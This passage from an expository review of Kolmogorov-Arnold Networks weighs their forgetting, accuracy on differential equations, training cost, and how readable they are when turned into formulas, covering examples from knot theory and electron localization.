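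Yu and colleagues tried a more standard test. They divided MNIST into three tasks, the digits 0 to 2, 3 to 5 and 6 to 9, and trained networks on each in turn, with one pass through the data. Afterwards every KAN scored 0% on the first two tasks. The KAN with 400,000 parameters scored 95% on the third, while the MLP of the same size scored 74%, 65% and 88% on the three tasks. One of the comparisons at equal FLOPs suggests that the KAN didn't forget more simply because it learned the last task better. Both networks scored about 95% on that task, but the MLP still scored 50% and 55% on the earlier ones.

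The likely reason is that different digits overlap, unlike the five peaks. Images of a 2 and a 7 share many pixels at the same brightness, so learning one changes the parts of the curves that the other needs. Liu and colleagues said in the preprint that it was unclear how to define locality with many inputs. In the conference version, they go further, calling their own example "somewhat trivial" and attributing the effect to local curves rather than to the KAN architecture. They found that even with one input, a deeper KAN partly lost the ability.

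### Later tests on equations

The results on differential equations have held up better. Dzimah, Rubio Herranz and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Benchmark of Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, compared KANs and MLPs on nine equations, including those for population growth, heat and waves. They gave both kinds of network roughly equal parameter counts, trained them with Adam for the same number of steps, and repeated each run from ten random starts.

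The best KAN had a lower average error than the best MLP on all nine equations. Its error was about 40 times lower for population growth but only 1.9 times lower for heat. Dzimah and colleagues put the typical improvement at around tenfold, although it was between about twofold and ninefold on the five partial differential equations. KANs' results also varied much less between random starts.

However, these networks were tiny, with roughly 100 to 200 parameters for the four ordinary differential equations and about 700 for Laplace's equation. MLPs this small can be very hard to train. On the population equation, an MLP with four hidden layers of five nodes had an average error of 90%, and the spread of errors suggests that nine of its ten runs collapsed to an output of zero. People can usually use a larger MLP. In Liu and colleagues' own tests with Adam, much larger MLPs caught up with KANs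 or overtook them with more training steps. Dzimah and colleagues did not compare training times, because they consider accuracy more important in this field. Their KANs generally needed fewer steps, but each step of a spline KAN requires more computation.

KANs have an advantage when the target is a smooth function, the data are free of noise and the network has to be small. Someone who needs the lowest error for a given amount of computing time has much less reason to choose one.

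### Training speed

Liu and colleagues estimate that KANs are usually ten times slower to train than MLPs with the same number of parameters. They call this an engineering problem that they had not tried hard to solve. Training is slow partly because the program builds each cubic bump in stages from simpler ones, and partly because every connection has a different curve, so a graphics processor (GPU) cannot put a large batch of data through a single function.

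The slowdown varies widely between tasks. For the conference version, Liu and colleagues saved a lot of time on differential equations by switching off the part of their program that handles named formulas. A small KAN then trained as fast as a much larger MLP on the simplest Poisson problem. KANs still took six times as long as MLPs on Allen-Cahn and more than 50 times as long on MNIST, where updating the grids for 784 inputs added to the training time.

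Later designs replace B-splines with curves that take less computation. *Hardware-Oriented Inference Complexity of Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Khalid, Freire et al., 2026) describes versions that use Gaussian bumps, Chebyshev polynomials or sine waves. Gaussian bumps of equal width on a fixed grid are shifted copies of one another, so a program can compute them once and reuse them for many connections. This avoids much of the computation that splines require, but each connection still has several weights, while a connection in an MLP has one. Khalid and colleagues did not measure training times, so their analysis does not show how much of the tenfold gap these designs close.

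FLOP counts can overstate the computation needed to run a trained KAN. A cubic spline with 50 intervals has 53 bumps, but only four are non-zero at any given input. The usual formula counts all 53, which gives 1,563 operations. A specialised chip can compute just the four non-zero bumps, so a finer grid doesn't add arithmetic. GPUs generally compute all 53 because they handle large, regular calculations more efficiently than selective ones. Yu and colleagues' counts are therefore reasonable for training and for running KANs on GPUs, but too high for specialised chips. Even on those chips, a KAN connection uses more resources than an MLP connection, so the KAN has to be smaller to compensate.

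### Transformers and other large models

MLPs hold a large share of the parameters in transformers, the networks behind large language models, so a more efficient replacement would be valuable. Liu and colleagues suggested replacing the MLPs with KAN layers to make "kansformers", but did not test the idea. Other researchers soon tried KAN layers in image networks, including vision transformers. Dzimah and colleagues describe hybrids of KANs, convolutional layers and transformer blocks as competitive at tasks such as dividing an image into regions. This shows that KAN layers can work inside larger networks, but not that they make those networks better.

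The case for using KANs in large language models is still speculative. Yu and colleagues' results on text and images give little reason to expect a gain, and the extra arithmetic would be a serious problem at that scale. Liu and colleagues leave open whether tasks such as language modelling have the smooth structure that KANs exploit, and whether training would find it.

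## Can people read a trained KAN?

Every curve in a KAN is a function of one variable, so anyone can plot it. But the plots alone don't explain what the network computes. A [2,5,1] KAN has 15 curves even when three would be enough, and none is labeled with the function it resembles. Liu and colleagues therefore shrink the network first and then replace the remaining curves with familiar functions, which turns the KAN into a formula.

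### From network to formula

The shrinking starts during training. Liu and colleagues define the size of a curve as the average of its absolute output over the data, and train the network to minimise

prediction error + strength × (total size + entropy),

where the bracket adds up both quantities over all layers. The total size, or L1 penalty, pushes every curve towards zero. The entropy of a layer is −Σ p log p, where p is each curve's share of the layer's total size, and it is lowest when a few curves do all the work. The first layer of a [2,5,1] KAN has ten curves. Its entropy is log 10 ≈ 2.3 if they are equally large and log 2 ≈ 0.7 if only two equal ones remain. The L1 penalty alone was not enough, because without the entropy term the network kept many duplicate curves.

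Pruning then removes whole nodes. The program keeps a hidden node only if its largest incoming curve and its largest outgoing curve both have a size above 0.01.

The last step is symbolification. A user who thinks a curve is a sine can't simply substitute sin x, because the network may have learned a shifted or stretched version. The program records the curve's inputs x and outputs y, and fits

y ≈ c · f(ax + b) + d,

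where f is the chosen function. It searches a grid of values for a and b, and finds c and d by linear regression. It can also suggest candidates for f, or pick the best match for every curve automatically.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a hypothetical user, Alice, who has data from exp(sin(πx) + y²) but doesn't know the formula. She starts with a [2,5,1] KAN. The penalties make four of the five hidden nodes useless, and pruning removes them, leaving a [2,1,1] KAN. Alice recognises a sine, a parabola and an exponential in the three plots and sets the curves to those functions, which leaves only 12 numbers to train, four for each curve. After training, the error falls to the limit of the computer's precision, so she knows the formula is right, and the program prints 1.0e^(1.0y² + 1.0 sin(3.14x)).

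*Geometry-Aware R-Structured Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) describes reproducing this example in MATLAB. The model went from 195 parameters to 51 and then to 12, and the process ended with the exact formula.

The result depends on the settings, however. In the conference version, Liu and colleagues show that with no penalty all five hidden nodes stay active, some of them nearly identical. With a penalty strength of 0.001, two nodes stay active, one the negative of the other, and at 0.1 only one does. Some random starts also produce a larger network than necessary, and a grid that is too coarse leads to several curves where one would be enough. A user who doesn't already know the answer has to decide which of several networks to believe.

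### Adding velocities

The identity that lets a two-layer KAN add velocities in relativity is based on the fact that rapidities add. If u is a velocity as a fraction of the speed of light, its rapidity is arctanh u. The preprint mistakenly has arctan, the ordinary inverse tangent, and the conference version corrects this to arctanh. For two velocities of half the speed of light, the correct formula gives 0.8 and the misprinted one gives 0.73.

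Liu and colleagues' evidence doesn't support their suggestion that someone who had never heard of rapidity could have discovered it from the KAN. They recognised the identity in hindsight, from the number of layers. Their pruned network also had two hidden nodes (shape [2,2,1]), but the rapidity formula needs only one, so the network's curves may have represented something else. They admit that very compact networks can be harder to interpret, because the information is "squashed into a smaller space than what we are comfortable with".

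### Predicting the signature of a knot

The first test on a real research problem came from knot theory. A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, and an invariant is a quantity that stays the same when the loop is deformed without being cut. Invariants can be geometric, such as certain lengths and volumes, or algebraic, such as the signature, which is an even whole number.

In 2021 a team at Google DeepMind trained an MLP to predict the signature from geometric invariants. Liu and colleagues recount that the team then measured how strongly each input affected the prediction. Three inputs stood out: the longitudinal translation λ, and the real and imaginary parts, μᵣ and μᵢ, of the meridional translation. Mathematicians combined them into a quantity called the slope, λμᵣ/(μᵣ² + μᵢ²), and proved a limit on how far it can differ from twice the signature.

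Liu and colleagues gave the same task to a [17,1,14] KAN, with 17 invariants as inputs and 14 possible signatures as outputs. With 31 curves and about 200 parameters, it predicted 81.6% of signatures correctly, compared with 78.0% for DeepMind's MLP, which had about 300,000 parameters. The plot of the KAN showed the same three important inputs, and a KAN given only those three still scored 78.2%.

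Soon after the preprint appeared, a group at Georgia Tech found that an MLP with only 60 parameters reaches 80% accuracy, 1.6 percentage points below the 200-parameter KAN. Liu and colleagues report this in a note to their table, describing the result as public but unpublished, and call it good news because it means that such problems need little computing power. The result also removes the evidence that KANs are much more efficient than MLPs, since DeepMind's network, which the KAN beat, was far bigger than the task required.

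DeepMind identified μᵢ as the most important input, while Liu and colleagues identified μᵣ using a KAN. When Liu and colleagues trained on one input at a time, μᵣ alone gave 65.0% accuracy and μᵢ alone gave 43.8%. The slope formula makes this plausible, since reversing the sign of μᵣ reverses the sign of the slope, while reversing the sign of μᵢ leaves the slope unchanged. But the two findings could both be correct, because DeepMind measured how sensitive a particular network was to each input, not how well each input predicts the signature by itself.

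Liu and colleagues also tried to recover the slope formula from KANs trained on the three inputs.

| Source of the formula | Form | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians, after DeepMind's analysis | λμᵣ/(μᵣ² + μᵢ²) | 83.1% |
| [3,1] KAN | Sine, absolute value and exponential | 62.6% |
| [3,1,1] KAN | Exponentials inside a tangent | 71.9% |
| [3,2,1] KAN | Long nest of sines, tangents and exponentials | 84.0% |
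| [3,2,1] KAN, refitted as a ratio of polynomials | 4.76λμᵣ/(3.09μᵢ + 6.05μᵣ² + 3.54μᵢ²) | 82.8% |
| One [3,1] KAN divided by another | Ratio using only λ and μᵣ | 77.8% |

The most accurate formula is nearly unreadable. Liu and colleagues got one resembling the mathematicians' formula only after they told the program to look for a ratio of polynomials, and they already knew that the answer was a ratio. A mathematician who didn't know this would have had little reason to prefer that formula to the longer, more accurate one.

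In another experiment, Liu and colleagues looked for relations among all 18 quantities, including the signature, without choosing one to predict. They trained an [18,1,1] KAN to tell real knots from fake ones, which they made by shuffling each quantity among the knots. They fixed the last curve as a narrow bell with its peak at zero, so the network had to learn curves whose sum is close to zero for real knots. Such a sum is a relation between the quantities. The 200 networks they trained fell into three groups. The first recovered the dependence of the signature on the translations. The second recovered the dependence of a certain volume on the product of two translations, which follows from the volume's definition. The third led to a known inequality between two lengths. Liu and colleagues write that they "have not discovered anything new yet".

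### Trapped and spreading electrons

The physics example concerns Anderson localization, in which disorder in a material traps electrons. An electron's quantum state may spread through the whole material, which lets it carry current, or stay confined to a small region. The mobility edge is the boundary between the two kinds of state. Liu and colleagues simulated one-dimensional models with a pattern that never exactly repeats, and trained KANs to classify each state as spread out or confined. They fixed the last curve as a sigmoid, which turns a number into a probability, so the mobility edge lies where the sigmoid's input is zero.

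Physicists already knew the exact edge for the models in question. In the generalized Aubry-André model it is

αE + 2λ − 2 = 0,

where E is the energy, λ is now the strength of the repeating pattern, and α controls the pattern's shape. Alice, again hypothetical, trains a [4,2,1,1] KAN. She sees that it ignores the fourth input, a phase that indeed has no effect. Most of the other curves look straight or parabolic, so she restricts the program to those two shapes and gets

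1.52E² + 21.06αE + 0.66E + 3.55α² + 0.91α + 45.13λ − 54.45 = 0.

This formula classifies 99.0% of states correctly, compared with 99.2% for the exact law. Liu and colleagues propose deleting the four small terms and rounding the rest. The remaining terms are the right ones, but their coefficients are off. At α = 0 the true edge is at λ = 1, while the shortened formula puts it at about 1.21. The small terms had offset errors in the large ones, so a careful user would refit the formula after deleting them.

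The modified Aubry-André model is harder. Its electrons can jump between distant sites, with a strength that falls off at a rate p. The exact edge is E + eᵖ − λ cosh p = 0. A [4,2,1,1] KAN trained from scratch reached about 75% accuracy. A [4,3,1,1] KAN reached 98.4%, and still scored 97.7% after it was pruned to [4,2,1,1]. The smaller network could therefore represent the boundary, but training found it only when it started from the larger network.

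The fully automatic formula for this model is a complicated combination of sines, arctangents and exponentials. Alice simplifies it by choosing some of the functions herself. The table lists the accuracies from Liu and colleagues' conference paper.

| Formula for the modified model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Exact law | 98.6% |
| Fully automatic | 97.1% |
| Automatic, after pruning a node | 97.7% |
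| Some curves set by hand to lines or parabolas, the rest automatic | 97.7% |
| Curves for p set to cosh, the others to lines or parabolas | 96.6% |
| All curves set to lines or parabolas | 95.4% |

Each intervention makes the formula shorter, usually with a small loss of accuracy. Liu and colleagues present this as a way for scientists to choose how simple they want the formula to be. But the version with cosh, which comes closest to the true law, is less accurate than the more complicated ones, so choosing by accuracy would have led Alice, their fictional user, away from it. She had to guess that the law involved cosh, which Liu and colleagues already knew.

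### How reliable are the formulas?

Many programs already search for formulas that fit data, a task called symbolic regression. Liu and colleagues report in the conference version that KANs ranked second to last on GEOBENCH, a benchmark for such programs, ahead of only EQL, which is also based on a neural network. They explain that KANs are flexible enough to fit functions that have no neat formula, which is a handicap when the aim is to find one.

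They also reply that benchmarks miss two advantages. One is that a user can watch a KAN train, see what has gone wrong and step in, whereas symbolic regression usually either succeeds or fails without explanation. This is plausible, but the paper supports it with Alice's story rather than a test with real scientists. The other is that KANs can learn functions missing from the program's library. A KAN trained on exp(J₀(20x) + y²) learned the shape of the rapidly wiggling Bessel function J₀ without having been given it. A person would still have to recognise the curve, but would know that something was missing from the library.

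The weak point is matching each learned curve to a named function, because many functions look alike over a short range when they have four adjustable constants. The long knot formula contains the term (1 − 0.01λ)³, which is nearly a straight line unless λ is large, so the cube probably doesn't reflect anything about knots. The choice of function also depends on how one weighs accuracy against simplicity. *KAN-SR* (2025) offers two rules. One picks the function with the lowest error, and the other multiplies the error by 5 for each unit of complexity, so a function that is one unit more complex must cut the error more than fivefold to be chosen.

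The tests in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) show that an ordinary KAN can be very accurate without being close to a formula. They used ten formulas from a standard benchmark and three network designs. Ordinary KANs had a typical error of 0.04% of the target's spread, compared with 0.44% for S2KAN, a variant that favours named functions during training. But on a score for how symbolic the trained network is, S2KAN did better in 114 of 180 comparisons and tied in the other 66.

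KANs do better in *Discovering the Gell-Mann-Okubo Formula with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026), which reports that a KAN recovered a known formula that gives the masses of eight particles related to the proton from two of their properties, isospin I and hypercharge Y. The KAN's typical error was 1.10 MeV, compared with 3.18 MeV for PySR, a widely used symbolic regression program. Adding rules from physics reduced PySR's error to 0.75 MeV but made its formulas more complicated. When the researchers left out some of the particles, the KAN still found compact formulas of the right kind, but PySR did not.

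This is a rediscovery, and an easier one than it sounds. The KAN's formula is

mass = 1115.50 − 188.26Y + 39.14 I(I + 1) − 17.03Y².

The KAN's formula has four fitted constants, and the eight particles have only four different combinations of I and Y, so a close fit was almost guaranteed. The Gell-Mann-Okubo formula has three constants because it fixes the coefficient of Y² at −1/4 times the coefficient of I(I + 1). That constraint would make the Y² coefficient −9.8 here, but in the KAN's formula it is −17.0. The KAN's formula has the right terms but lacks the constraint that gives the Gell-Mann-Okubo formula its predictive power.

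Within four months of the original paper, Liu's group released *KAN 2.0* (2024), which adds nodes that multiply, so a network no longer has to build a product out of squares. It also adds a compiler that turns a known formula into a KAN, so scientists can start training from what they already know. The paper's examples include conserved quantities and symmetries in physics. These tools make the method more practical, but they rely even more on the user's knowledge.

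### Readable by design

Researchers who try to understand how neural networks work internally mostly study networks that have already been trained in the usual way. Liu and colleagues call this passive interpretability research. They class KANs as active interpretability research, in which researchers design the network or its training so that people can understand the result.

In a small test of whether the design matters, Liu and colleagues' preprint also describes networks with learnable splines on the nodes and ordinary weights on the connections. They trained these networks on the simple formulas that KANs had learned in a readable form. By their own visual judgement, the results were much harder to interpret, probably because the weights can mix the inputs in too many ways. Yu and colleagues found that such networks match KANs in accuracy. So putting the curves on the connections may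 help people read a network even if it doesn't make the network more accurate.

Trained KANs are easiest to read when they are small. The KANs that Liu and colleagues interpret have at most a few dozen curves, while the [784,100,10] KAN they trained on handwritten digits has 79,400. Depth also makes a KAN harder to read, because each layer puts the previous layer's formulas inside new ones. Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic—KAN*, warn that a deep KAN written out as a formula can be as opaque as an ordinary MLP, even though each of its pieces is simple.

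Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, agree that larger KANs become hard to interpret, and try to make them smaller during training. Their networks have a gate on each connection, which training can close, and a possible exit after each layer, so training also determines the depth. The training objective favors networks that have small errors and a short description. Closing connections was not enough by itself, but combining it with a choice of depth produced much smaller networks that were as accurate as the alternatives or more so, on test formulas, simulated systems and real data. This method can avoid a large KAN where a small one is enough, but it doesn't make a large one readable when the task needs it.

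Faroughi and colleagues start each unit in their network as a mixture of named functions, such as sines, powers and exponentials, and training gradually narrows the mixture to one. The finished network is already a formula, so nobody has to guess names for its curves afterwards. But it can use only functions from its library, so it loses the ability to draw an unfamiliar curve like the Bessel function.
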